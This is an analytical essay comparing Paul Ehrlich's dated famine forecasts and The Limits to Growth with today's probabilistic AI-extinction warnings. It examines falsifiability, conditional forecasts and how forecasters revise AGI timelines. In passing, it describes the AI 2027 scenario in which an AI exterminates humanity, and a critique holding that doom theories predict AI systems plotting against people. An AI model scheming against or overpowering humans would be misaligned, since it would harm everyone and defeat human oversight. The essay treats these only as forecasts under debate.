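# Dated predictions and probabilistic risk claims in the doom warnings of the 1970s and in AI warnings today

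## The comparison with the 1970s and the reply from probability

In the late 1960s and the 1970s, several well-known scientists warned that population growth, pollution and the depletion of raw materials would soon bring worldwide famine and collapse. The great famines they predicted did not happen. In recent years a growing number of researchers have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone, and critics answer that the public has heard such warnings before. A common reply is that the older forecasters named dates and said flatly what would happen, so events could prove them wrong, whereas AI researchers speak in probabilities. Both sides tend to be too sure about whether this difference is real and whether it makes the newer warnings more credible.

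Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, was the most famous of the older forecasters. His book *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. It sold more than three million copies, according to Edgy Optimist's *False Prophets of Doom*, one of many hostile commentaries that followed Ehrlich's death in March 2026. The Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, industrialists and officials, commissioned a more technical treatment of similar worries, *The Limits to Growth* (1972). For it, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a computer model called World3 to trace how population, industry, food, resources and pollution might develop up to 2100.

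The nearest AI counterpart to those books is *AI 2027*, a detailed story of the near future published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In one of its endings, an AI exterminates humanity in 2030. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) quotes that ending at the start of *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a long attack on such forecasts. Other warnings give little more than a probability. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. People in the field call such a figure a p(doom). Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines it as the probability that AI will cause human extinction, though some people also count comparable catastrophes.

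### How critics draw the comparison

Pessimists Archive made an early and blunt version of the comparison in *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023). The essay criticizes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who had just written in *Time* magazine that if anyone builds an AI with more than human intelligence, the "most likely result" is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". It opens with a sentence about the end coming within fifteen years, lets the reader assume Yudkowsky wrote it, and then reveals that Ehrlich did. It portrays both men as fatalists who treat the decisive battle as already lost. Pessimists Archive also blames Ehrlich's ideas for forced sterilization in India and the one-child policy in China, and expects a halt to AI research to cause deaths that new drugs would have prevented.

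Ehrlich's death brought his record back into the news. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* bases its case against him on outcomes. The world death rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, and the share of undernourished people in developing countries fell from 37 percent around 1970 to 8.2 percent in 2024. The dispute continued in December, when Jerusalem Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objected to a eulogy in a leading scientific journal that called him a visionary.

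Other critics place AI at the end of a longer list. Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) opens with a warning from Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, followed by one from the climate activist Greta Thunberg and a 1970 warning from Ehrlich. James A. Lewis, in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, calls AI the latest in a series of panics, including famine and overpopulation, that all proved wrong. This is an inductive argument that because doom forecasts have always failed, this one probably will too. *Memetic Judo #1*, a short guide to answering the argument, grants that it is valid but calls it weak, a naive extrapolation of a historical trend. The argument has a further difficulty when the forecast is human extinction, because anyone alive to check past extinction forecasts would find that they had all failed.

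Nuclear war is an awkward case on Lewis's list, because he holds that it did pose a real threat to whole societies and that dismantling arsenals has reduced that threat. So he accepts that a danger can be real even though the catastrophe never happened, which is the point people want to make when they warn in probabilities.

Two critics describe what the warnings have in common. Ben Landau-Taylor, in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, describes a recurring social process. Intellectuals work out a danger that is possible in principle, some of them vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, activists and journalists drop the caveats, and the public gradually loses interest after twenty or thirty years. The computer scientist Ben Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, finds the likeness in method. He argues that Ehrlich, the World3 team and the AI forecasters all extended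 exponential curves, and that charts and simulations made the results look more objective than they were. Attaching probabilities to the AI forecasts would not answer his objection.

### What a weather forecaster can commit to

A weather forecaster can make four kinds of statement about Saturday. "It will rain on Saturday" is a *dated prediction*, a claim that a named event will happen by a named time. "If the wind stays in the west, it will rain on Saturday" is a *conditional forecast*, and if the wind turns east, a dry Saturday doesn't count for or against it. A *scenario* is a detailed story, such as one in which the front arrives at noon, the river floods by four and the council closes the bridge. An emergency planner may write such a story to check whether the sandbags are in the right place, without thinking it likely, and each added detail makes the whole story less likely. "There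 is a 30 percent chance of rain on Saturday" is a *probabilistic claim*.

A statement is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would show it false, so even a true statement can be falsifiable. A flat prediction on Friday that it will rain on Saturday is falsifiable, because a dry Saturday would show it false. A forecast of a 30 percent chance of rain is consistent with either outcome, so no single day can show it wrong. A few hundred days with the same forecast can, because rain should fall on roughly three in ten of them. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, names the weather as one of the data-rich fields in which forecasts of a complex system can be useful. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked against a similar series of cases.

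Forecasters often mix these forms. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives an example of a conditional question, how a Democratic win at the next election would change the chances of a stock market crash, which combines a condition and a probability in one forecast. Hubinger's statement combines a probability with a deadline.

### The reply as an argument

The reply draws on a way of reasoning that the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, put in one line of arithmetic. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1 percentage points, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. (A thousandth of a world population of 8.3 billion is 8.3 million.) The sum does not require extinction to be likely, it contains no date, and a world that survives does not refute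 it. Turned against the comparison with Ehrlich, this way of thinking gives an argument in three steps:

1. The forecasts of the 1970s were dated and categorical.
2. Warnings about AI are probabilistic.
3. So the failure of the 1970s forecasts says little about the warnings about AI.

The claim about the 1970s would fail if the main forecasts contained hedges, meaning any wording that reduces what a forecaster commits to, whether a condition, a disclaimer, a wide time window or a probability. The claim holds up well for Ehrlich's famines but looks doubtful for *The Limits to Growth*. Landau-Taylor, who is unsympathetic to the book, grants that it presented its work as a model, or as one way things could plausibly go. If he is right, the reply overstates the contrast, because one of the critics' two standard examples was already qualified.

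The claim about AI would be wrong if the influential warnings were flat predictions, or if their numbers were not probabilities in any useful sense. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Alex Wennerberg (2026) quotes one of the most alarming recent warnings, by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Coxon gives a deadline but no number in his warning, which reports what he thinks people at the AI companies believe. The writer Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, has given odds without a deadline.

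| Warning | Event | Deadline | Condition | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | within a decade | none | above 10% |
| Buck Shlegeris, 2026 | misaligned AI ends normal life, through death, enslavement or wider damage such as war | within a year | none | "maybe 20%" |
| Scott Alexander | AI wipes out humanity | none | none | one in five to one in three |
| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | AI kills everyone | end of the decade | none | "could" |
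| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2023 | everyone on Earth dies | none | someone builds superhumanly smart AI | "most likely result" |

The reply fits Hubinger and Shlegeris well, but it fits badly with Yudkowsky, whom Pessimists Archive compared with Ehrlich. He makes a conditional forecast with near certainty, and the title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expresses no doubt at all. AI researchers in general, though, commonly talk in probabilities. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

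Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that odds of 10 percent were "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points", a phrase Hollis Robbins (2026) repeats in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. If that is fair, the numbers are closer to expressions of attitude than to a weather forecaster's 30 percent, and the second step is true only of the wording.

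The wording also tends to change as other people repeat it. Shendruk restates Hubinger's figure as a chance of destruction by 2030, although Hubinger's "within the next decade" ran to 2036. Coxon said on television that the human species might not be here in five years, and Marcus (2026) answers with a flat denial in his title, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. That denial is a natural response to a dated prediction, but it does not by itself contradict somebody who said that the event might happen.

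Finally, the conclusion would fail if the old forecasts went wrong for a reason unrelated to their form. If Ehrlich had written that mass famine in the 1970s was 80 percent likely, the decade would still have counted against him, because he would still have underestimated what farmers could do. According to Pessimists Archive, agricultural efficiency tripled while the population doubled. A percentage would have made his forecast less embarrassing, but it would not have corrected his reasoning. AI warnings therefore repeat his mistake only to the extent that they share his way of thinking, as Recht believes they do. A defender could reach the conclusion without mentioning probability, by arguing that machines with goals of their own are a different problem from food supply.

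### When AI becomes capable and what harm it does

A warning about AI usually contains two forecasts. A *timeline forecast* gives the date when AI will reach some capability, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI at least as good as top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. A *risk claim* concerns the harm that such AI will do. Writers who hedge one of these heavily may state the other without any hedge. Alexander (2026), *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, argues without hedging that each generation of models is more intelligent than the last and that AI will at some point pass human intelligence. Alexander gives odds only on whether it then kills us.

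Pinker's essay shows how easily dated predictions and probabilistic risk claims are confused. He reports Alexander's odds of extinction, notes that Alexander has given no dates, and then supplies one himself, 2027, the "modal" year in *AI 2027*. The mode here is the single most likely year for the building of AGI. Landau-Taylor quotes a clarification that the forecasters' medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving, ranged from 2028 to 2032. The extermination in the story comes in 2030. If 2027 ends without AGI, that will be some evidence against a timeline forecast and almost none against Alexander's odds of extinction.

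A correct forecast of a trend also doesn't show that the predicted disaster will follow. In November 2026, Wennerberg reports, the AI Futures Project forecast that on the current path AI would match the abilities of an AI company's research staff at some point in 2027. If that happens, the group will have been right about capability, but the question of harm will still be open. The population growth that alarmed Ehrlich did continue, from 3.5 billion people in 1968 to 8.3 billion today, but the famines he expected from it did not follow.

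### Being wrong and being impossible to show wrong

Critics of AI warnings make two charges that conflict. Pessimists Archive makes both within a page. It says history will prove Yudkowsky as wrong as Ehrlich. It also asks by what date he would admit his error if doom had not arrived, and answers that he never will. But if nothing that happens could count against Yudkowsky's claim, history cannot prove it wrong.

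Matthew Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, distinguish more clearly between being wrong and being unfalsifiable. They write that being wrong is normal in science. Their main complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares is that a theory which makes predictions only about future superintelligent AI, and none that anyone can test on earlier systems, is "functionally unfalsifiable". But they also argue that the theory would most naturally lead one to expect today's AI systems to plot against people, and that users rarely if ever catch them doing so. This argument counts as evidence against the theory only if the theory can be tested. The two charges are consistent if the critics mean that the theory did make a prediction and Yudkowsky and Soares then explained its failure away.

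The reply from probability answers the charge that a warning was wrong, but not the charge that it cannot be shown wrong, and it may strengthen that second charge. The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, accepts that today's warnings differ in form from earlier ones and criticizes them for it. He argues that earlier alarmists damaged their credibility by announcing that nothing could prevent catastrophe, while today's are "more cagey" and can declare that they were 90 percent right if humanity is still here in ten years. The joke is slightly unfair, since someone who put the risk at 0.1 percent also expected survival, and with more confidence. Mueller is right, however, that ten years without catastrophe would not refute Hubinger. Harford describes the same problem for forecasters, who usually test a prediction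 by defining the event, setting a deadline and waiting. When the event is the death of all humans, he writes, waiting is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic".

Refusing to concede a failed forecast is a different fault from making a forecast that nothing could refute. Ehrlich's predictions about the 1970s were falsifiable, and they were false. Because they named a date, the error was plain to everyone else, but Ehrlich still did not admit it. Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb* quotes Matthew Yglesias, who was galled that Ehrlich seemed "unchastened by his wrongness".

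## Named dates, and what forecasters said when they passed

### Ehrlich's deadlines and the Paddocks'

Ehrlich (1968) put his most famous forecast on the first page of *The Population Bomb*. He wrote that the battle to feed humanity was over and that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death". They would starve "in spite of any crash programs" that governments might start, and nothing could now prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. The forecast includes a rough number, a decade and a measurable consequence, and Ehrlich ruled out in advance the explanation that someone had acted in time.

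He was more careful in the book's later part on food, where he wrote that the scale of the coming famines was difficult to guess and set out two views. If the optimists were right, the misery of 1968 would last for perhaps two more decades. If the pessimists were right, massive famines would come soon, "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's". He thought that most of the evidence so far favored the pessimists, and that people should plan as if they were right. The book therefore contains both a flat prediction about the 1970s and a hedged one with a later deadline. The claim that the old forecasts were dated and categorical fits his prologue better than the part on food.

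Ehrlich was bolder with journalists. In August 1969 he told the New York Times that "unless we are extremely lucky", everybody would "disappear in a cloud of blue steam in 20 years". A hostile blog post, *Paul Ehrlich's Cloud of Blue Steam*, traces the remark to the issue of August 10. The hedge is small, since it leaves survival a chance of perhaps a few percent. In 1970 he told CBS News that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come", by which he meant an utter breakdown of the planet's capacity to support humanity. Pessimists Archive later used this sentence to surprise its readers. Smithsonian's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* notes that Ehrlich told readers of his book to treat its imagined futures as possibilities, but that he sometimes slipped into the language of prediction there, and did so more often elsewhere.

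In *Famine 1975!* (1967), the brothers William Paddock, an agronomist, and Paul Paddock, a retired diplomat, argued that from 1975 the United States would no longer have enough surplus grain for all the countries that needed it, and that Americans should decide beforehand which countries to save. A 1968 review, the World Socialist Movement's *Threat of Famine*, describes the expected result as prolonged famines involving billions of people.

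| Forecast | Deadline | Event | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddock and Paddock, 1967 | 1975 | American grain can no longer cover the world's food shortage | none in the title |
| Ehrlich's prologue, 1968 | end of 1979 | hundreds of millions starve and the world death rate rises | none |
| Ehrlich's first chapter, 1968 | early 1980s | massive famines | if the pessimists are right |
| Ehrlich in the New York Times, 1969 | 1989 | everybody disappears | "unless we are extremely lucky" |
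| Ehrlich on CBS News, 1970 | 1985 | the planet can no longer support humanity | none |

Both authors changed their dates. A commentary published by Cambridge University Press (2017) notes that later editions of *The Population Bomb* moved the mass starvation to the 1980s. William Paddock seems to have dropped the 1975 date well before that year arrived. The Milwaukee Journal's *World Faces Big Famine, Expert Says* (1970) reports that he told a Rotary Club lunch that January that the famines would come "sooner or later" and were "absolutely inevitable". He still presented the famines as certain, but without a date, no particular year could prove him wrong. The brothers reissued their book as *Time of Famines* (1976), a year after the deadline.

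### Deaths from hunger

Ehrlich's "hundreds of millions" must mean at least 200 million. The world had about four billion people in the 1970s, so 200 million deaths in ten years would have raised the annual death rate from about 12 per thousand people to about 17. According to Smithsonian, a widely accepted count by the economist Stephen Devereux puts starvation deaths in that decade at four to five million, most of them because of war. Ehrlich's number was at least 40 times too high. The death rate fell during the decade, although he had said nothing could stop it from rising.

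How far Ehrlich's forecast missed depends on which deaths are counted. Devereux counted people who died in famines. Ehrlich started from a larger figure, an estimate by the Population Crisis Committee, a lobbying group, that at least 3.5 million people, mostly children, would starve in 1968 alone. He explained that hungry people often die of disease as they weaken, so official records undercount deaths from hunger. On this broader definition, ten years at the 1968 rate would have produced about 35 million deaths, still only a sixth of the lowest number he could have meant. He also expected the rate to rise, and called the current toll "a mere handful" compared with the one that was coming.

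Famines continued, but they became much less deadly. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* counts about five new famines a decade from 1870 to the middle of the twentieth century and about four a decade since. Human Progress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past* cites figures from the research site Our World in Data showing that famines commonly killed more than ten million people a decade until the 1960s and now kill one or two million. The catalogue behind these counts includes only famines that killed at least 100,000 people, but smaller famines could not have killed enough people to make up the difference.

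This matters for grading Ehrlich because he also wrote, less specifically, "But there will be famines." Famines did follow in the 1970s, in Bangladesh, Cambodia and parts of Africa, and he later cited them in his defense. But famines had occurred in every decade for a century, so even someone who thought population growth was harmless would have expected a few more. His forecast differed from what everybody else believed only in the number he gave and the rise he predicted in the death rate.

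India was the clearest test of Ehrlich's warnings. He quoted Raymond Ewell, an expert on the country, who didn't see how it could feed another 200 million people by 1980. Ewell thought India might manage by 1990 and certainly could by 2000. Its population then grew by nearly that much, and Indian farmers, many of them planting new varieties of wheat, grew enough grain to prevent the feared collapse. Ewell's error about timing undermines his whole forecast, because he was predicting how quickly farming could improve compared with population growth, and he got the speed of farming wrong.

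### How the Ehrlichs explained the miss

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from political experts, along with their explanations when the forecasts failed. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he sorted the explanations into seven defenses. Some experts said that the conditions for the forecast were never met, or that an outside shock had intervened. Others said that the event had almost happened ("I was almost right"), or that it was still coming and the forecast was just "off on timing". Others said that politics was too chaotic to predict, that they had made the right mistake by erring on the safer side, or that something improbable had happened.

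Tetlock knew that any of these explanations can be true, but it bothered him that experts used them mainly when their forecasts had failed. He had asked experts beforehand how much each possible outcome would change their minds. Those whose forecasts failed then changed their minds much less than they had said they would, and those whose forecasts succeeded rarely volunteered that they had almost been wrong.

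Paul Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who co-wrote the book's first draft but was not named on the cover, published their own assessment, *The Population Bomb Revisited*, in 2009. They conceded that the famines had been smaller than they expected. This resembles Tetlock's "almost right", but a fortieth of the predicted deaths is too few to fit that description. They also estimated that perhaps 300 million people had died of hunger and related causes since the book appeared, which sounds similar to the hundreds of millions in the prologue.

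Three hundred million deaths over four decades is about 7.5 million a year, whereas the prologue's forecast implies at least 20 million. Even in 1968, the estimates Ehrlich collected were not far below 7.5 million. One magazine article he cited put deaths from malnutrition among Indian children alone at five million a year. So the total of 300 million is roughly consistent with hunger staying at its 1968 level, or rising more slowly than population did. It doesn't support a forecast that hunger would become many times worse. None of Tetlock's categories quite covers this way of defending a forecast, which is to broaden the definition of the event and lengthen the period until the original number fits. Ehrlich had already used the broad definition of starvation in 1968, but the extra thirty years were a later addition.

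The Ehrlichs' most useful admission was that they had underestimated the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops along with fertilizer and irrigation. Ehrlich already knew about these crops in 1968, when he called the "new wheat and rice varieties" a hopeful sign and said nobody could yet evaluate their potential. Tetlock's outside-shock defense therefore doesn't apply, since it would require the crops to have taken everyone by surprise. Ehrlich gave too little weight to the development that would prove his forecast wrong. Since he thought nobody could evaluate it yet, he should have given a probability for the 1970s, perhaps not a very high one, instead of being sure.

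The Ehrlichs wrote that the book's most serious flaw may have been that it was "much too optimistic" about the future, because threats such as climate change had turned out worse than they had known. Smithsonian reports that Ehrlich later regarded the fall in hunger as a temporary reprieve and still thought population growth was more likely to end through a rise in the death rate. When the New York Times revisited his forecasts in 2015, he said that timing means something very different to an ecologist than to an average person.

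In all of this, Ehrlich's defense is that his forecast was off on timing. Others have defended him the same way. According to the commentary from Cambridge University Press, he was clearly wrong in his timing, but some of what he forecast is now coming to pass, such as the loss of habitats and climate change. Those problems are serious, and Ehrlich did worry about the environment in 1968, but they aren't mass starvation, so they don't show that the famine forecast was merely late.

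A forecaster can fairly say that an event is merely late if its supposed causes are moving in the predicted direction, but more slowly. For hunger they moved the other way, and the share of people without enough to eat fell by more than half while the population more than doubled. Someone who took up Ehrlich's forecast in 1980 and postponed it by ten years would have been even more wrong in 1990. The forecast could still come true in some later century. Evidence from the 1970s can't rule that out, but it gives no reason to expect it either.

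### Dated claims about AI

Dated predictions are common in AI as well, and many have already failed. Jessica Taylor collects and grades them each year, and in *2025 in AI predictions* she finds that most of the claims due in 2025 overestimated how fast AI would advance. She notes that her sample is skewed, because people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect a lot to happen soon. Most of the entries concern what AI can do, but a few concern harm. For example, the policy researcher Miles Brundage said that AI capable of causing a very serious incident, with hundreds dead or billions in damage, would apparently arrive in 2025, a claim Taylor judged likely false.

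Some AI researchers have also put a date on the catastrophe itself. Max Harms, who works on AI safety, wrote in 2025 that his best guess was a strong chance that all humans would be effectively dead within six years. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, expected "the real AI" in about five years and thought extinction would probably follow within a few years of that. These forecasts are more hedged than Ehrlich's prologue, but they have deadlines in the early or middle 2030s, and if no catastrophe has happened by then, Harms and Krueger will have to explain why. AI warnings today still give dates less often than the doom warnings of the 1970s did, and more often give odds without a date.

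Elon Musk's forecasts come closest to the pattern of a date that keeps receding. In 2024 he said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year, a forecast Taylor grades as mostly false. He became more confident after the miss, saying in 2025 that digital superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". The programmer Victor Taelin likewise expected his company to have AGI by the end of 2025, and during 2025 wrote that AGI would more likely than not come in 2026.

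In 2024 the AI developer Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that a model in OpenAI's o-series, then its new line of reasoning models, would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for each of these seven famous mathematics problems. No o-series model solved one that year, and Taylor marked the prediction false.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each logical step, and two organizations that develop Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the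 Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). No human can comfortably read the proof. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026).

AI helped to solve a Millennium Prize problem less than eleven months after McLau's deadline. His prediction is still false as he wrote it, because the year was wrong, the model came from another company, and a mathematician guided the search. But someone who concluded at the end of 2025 that he had misjudged what AI could do in mathematics, and that such a proof must be decades away, would have made a much bigger mistake. "Off on timing" is a good defense here because the event happened soon after the deadline. He had also given himself a 40 percent chance of being wrong, so a miss was not much of an embarrassment.

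Whether Taelin was right depends largely on how AGI is defined. He had defined it as a program that could match his own ability to prove theorems in a proof assistant such as Lean. The AI of November 2026 seems to meet that standard, though it didn't come from his company. If AGI must instead match top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, the Riemann proof does little to show that it has arrived.

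### A median that moved both ways

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *AI 2027*, has made more dated predictions than almost anyone else in the field. He and his co-author Eli Lifland collected their past median forecasts for the arrival of AGI in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Neither has published a comparable series for the date of a catastrophe.

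| When Kokotajlo gave it | Median for AGI | Distance ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | 52 years |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 years |
| November 2020 | 2030 | 10 years |
| August 2021 | 2029 | 8 years |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 4½ years |
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2½ years |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 3 years |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | 5 years |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | 3 years |

The early rows are less certain than they look. The medians of 2070 and 2050 are later guesses at what Kokotajlo's stated probabilities implied. In 2018, on the forecasting site Metaculus, he put a 30 percent chance on machines matching human intelligence by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised it to 40 percent. The entry for November 2020 refers to a "point of no return", after which people could no longer change how AI turns out. He might have expected that point to come some time before or after AGI.

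Still, the distance to his median date shrank from about half a century to two and a half years, roughly doubled during 2025, and then shrank again, which doesn't fit the old joke that AGI is always the same number of years away. His median did not move later between the end of 2022 and January 2025. Lifland's median changed in a similar way from a later starting point. It was 2060 in 2021, 2050 in July 2022, 2038 in January 2024 and 2031 in April 2025, after which he moved it back to about the start of 2035.

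In 2025 the forecasters moved to later dates, which newspapers reported as though a deadline for doom had been postponed. The Guardian wrote in its headline that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". Several articles exaggerated the change by comparing 2027, the forecasters' mode, with a new median. Kokotajlo's own median moved later by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026. The mistake was easy to make because, as Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the overall timeline of *AI 2027* was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median was a year later, but the story still used the original timeline.

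In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland both reversed direction and moved their AGI forecasts about a year and a half earlier. They also moved up their forecasts for an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, which is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's forecast went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their main evidence came from METR, a group that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete, based on the time a skilled person needs for them. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how quickly this length doubles from five and a half months to four.

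Another of his reasons deserves more suspicion. He had assumed that an Automated Coder would need to handle tasks that take a person three years, with 80 percent reliability. He lowered this to one year because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. That may be sensible, but it brings the date forward by making the requirement easier to meet, and readers cannot check his impression of the model.

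These revisions differ from the Paddocks' in that none of Kokotajlo's medians has passed yet, since the earliest was 2027. He changed his dates before they could fail, gave reasons, and moved them both earlier and later. But Ehrlich also seems to have started moving his date before it passed, and a willingness to revise doesn't by itself distinguish a careful forecaster from one who keeps postponing the date. To tell them apart, one needs to know how an ideal forecaster's dates would change.

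### When a receding date is suspect

Suppose that AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each year in which it has not already arrived, and that a forecaster knows only this. The chance that it has still not arrived after *n* years is 0.9ⁿ, which falls to one half when *n* is log 0.5 divided by log 0.9, or about 6.6. Her median forecast is therefore about 6.6 years from now. If a year passes without AGI, the chance in each coming year is still 10 percent, so her median is again about 6.6 years away. This is a year later than her first date, although she made no mistake in either forecast.

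She could instead state the probability of AGI by one fixed date, such as the end of the tenth year from when she started.

| Years passed without AGI | Median, counted from the start | Chance of AGI by the end of year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 years | 65% |
| 1 | 7.6 years | 61% |
| 3 | 9.6 years | 52% |
| 5 | 11.6 years | 41% |
| 8 | 14.6 years | 19% |

The last column gives her probability for a fixed date, which, unlike the medians, should have no predictable drift. Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold next year, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. There is a 10 percent chance that AGI arrives during the year, which would raise the probability to 100 percent, and a 90 percent chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to 61 percent. The weighted average is 65 percent, the same as today's probability. If she expected to hold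 a higher number on average next year, she would already have a reason to raise it today.

People often misapply this rule, because "no predictable drift" describes an average over all the ways the year could go, including those in which the event happens. As years pass without the event, the probability that it will happen by a fixed date should fall. If a forecaster gives 65 percent for the next ten years, and five years later still gives 65 percent for the same date, she has raised the implied chance per year from about 10 percent to about 19. She may have good reasons, such as faster progress than she expected, but she should explain them.

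A date that recedes by more than a year per year doesn't prove bad faith either. A forecaster might be unable to tell whether AGI is close, with a 50 percent chance every year, or distant, with a 5 percent chance every year, and think the two equally likely. Her median is then just under three years away. If three years pass without AGI, she will be fairly sure that it is distant, and her new median will be almost eleven years away. What she learned in those three years has moved her date back by eleven years and lowered her probability of AGI within ten years of her first forecast from 70 to 39 percent.

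How much a missed date counts against a forecaster depends on the probability he had placed on the years that have passed. If he gave 10 percent to each of three years, there was a 73 percent chance that nothing would happen in any of them, and we should expect his median to move later. If he gave 90 percent to each, the chance of three misses was one in a thousand, and his method is almost certainly at fault. Ehrlich had placed nearly all his confidence on the 1970s, so he could not move mass starvation to a later decade with the same certainty without ignoring the years that had passed without it. Musk's "next year for sure" has the same defect.

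Kokotajlo's record allows a rough version of the fixed-date test, using the end of 2030 as the date. In November 2020 he gave about 50 percent for his point of no return by 2030. His medians from 2021 until the middle of 2025 all fell earlier than that, so his probability for 2030 must have been above 50 percent. It was back at about 50 percent in January 2026 and rose again in April, which leaves little overall change in five years. If the chance had been the same every year, five years without the event would have cut the figure from 50 to 29 percent, but hardly anyone thought AGI was equally likely in every year of the 2020s. A forecaster who had expected nothing before 2026 would have had no reason to lower his number when nothing happened by then. The record is consistent with honest updating but is too short and too loosely defined to prove it.

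Lifland's forecasts shifted more, and toward earlier dates rather than the receding ones that critics look for. In 2021 he gave a little over a 10 percent probability to AI transforming the world by 2036. He raised it to about 20 percent in July 2022, after he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge. By mid-2024 his median for AGI was 2035, which put his probability of AGI by 2036 above 50 percent. Anyone following these revisions could have guessed that the next would also bring AGI closer. A long run of changes in one direction usually means that a forecaster is responding too slowly to new evidence. In this case, the changes may all reflect one large surprise, the success of language models, which he took into account in several steps.

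Readers can apply the same test to some claims about extinction before their deadlines. Hubinger gave a chance above 10 percent that AI kills everyone within a decade of September 2026. If he spread the risk evenly over those years and learned nothing new, his probability of extinction by September 2036 should fall to about 5 percent by 2031. If he still says 10 percent for that date, he will in effect have doubled the yearly risk, and readers can ask him why. But if in 2031 he says 10 percent for "the next decade", the deadline will have moved to 2041, and readers would have no grounds to object, because a constant yearly risk would give the same figure. Readers can't test Alexander's odds this way because they have no deadline, which makes them harder to check than being stated as a probability does.

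The test also requires that the event stay the same. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier again in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also cleared up an ambiguity in their earlier forecasts. Some of them had been forecasting when AI would actually reach each milestone, and others when it would do so if nobody slowed it down. They wrote that their forecasts are now conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. If a government restrains the AI companies and 2030 passes without AGI, that will no longer count against them.

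## Conditions attached to a forecast

Nobody can fairly count a conditional forecast as a miss if its condition never held. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project made its AGI forecasts conditional on nobody slowing AI down. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) attached so many conditions and disclaimers to its warning of collapse that people still argue about whether it predicted anything. Critics overstate their case when they quote the book as a list of dates that passed without incident, as do defenders who say it contained no predictions.

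### The hedges of 1972

Near the start of the book, Meadows and colleagues give their main conclusion, that the world will reach the limits to growth within a hundred years if the "present growth trends" in population, industry, pollution, food production and resource use "continue unchanged". They write that "the most probable result" will be a sudden and uncontrollable fall in population and industrial capacity.

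The warning in *The Limits to Growth* had a condition, a time window that stays open until 2072, and a probability without a number. The probability applied only to the collapse, since the book stated flatly that the world would reach the limits. Calling collapse the most probable result is also a weaker claim than it seems. Elsewhere the book named several things that population might do, such as level off gradually, oscillate around an upper limit or collapse, and the most probable of several outcomes may have a chance well below half. Yudkowsky's "most likely result", in *Time*, has the same ambiguity, although the rest of his writing leaves little doubt that he meant something close to certainty.

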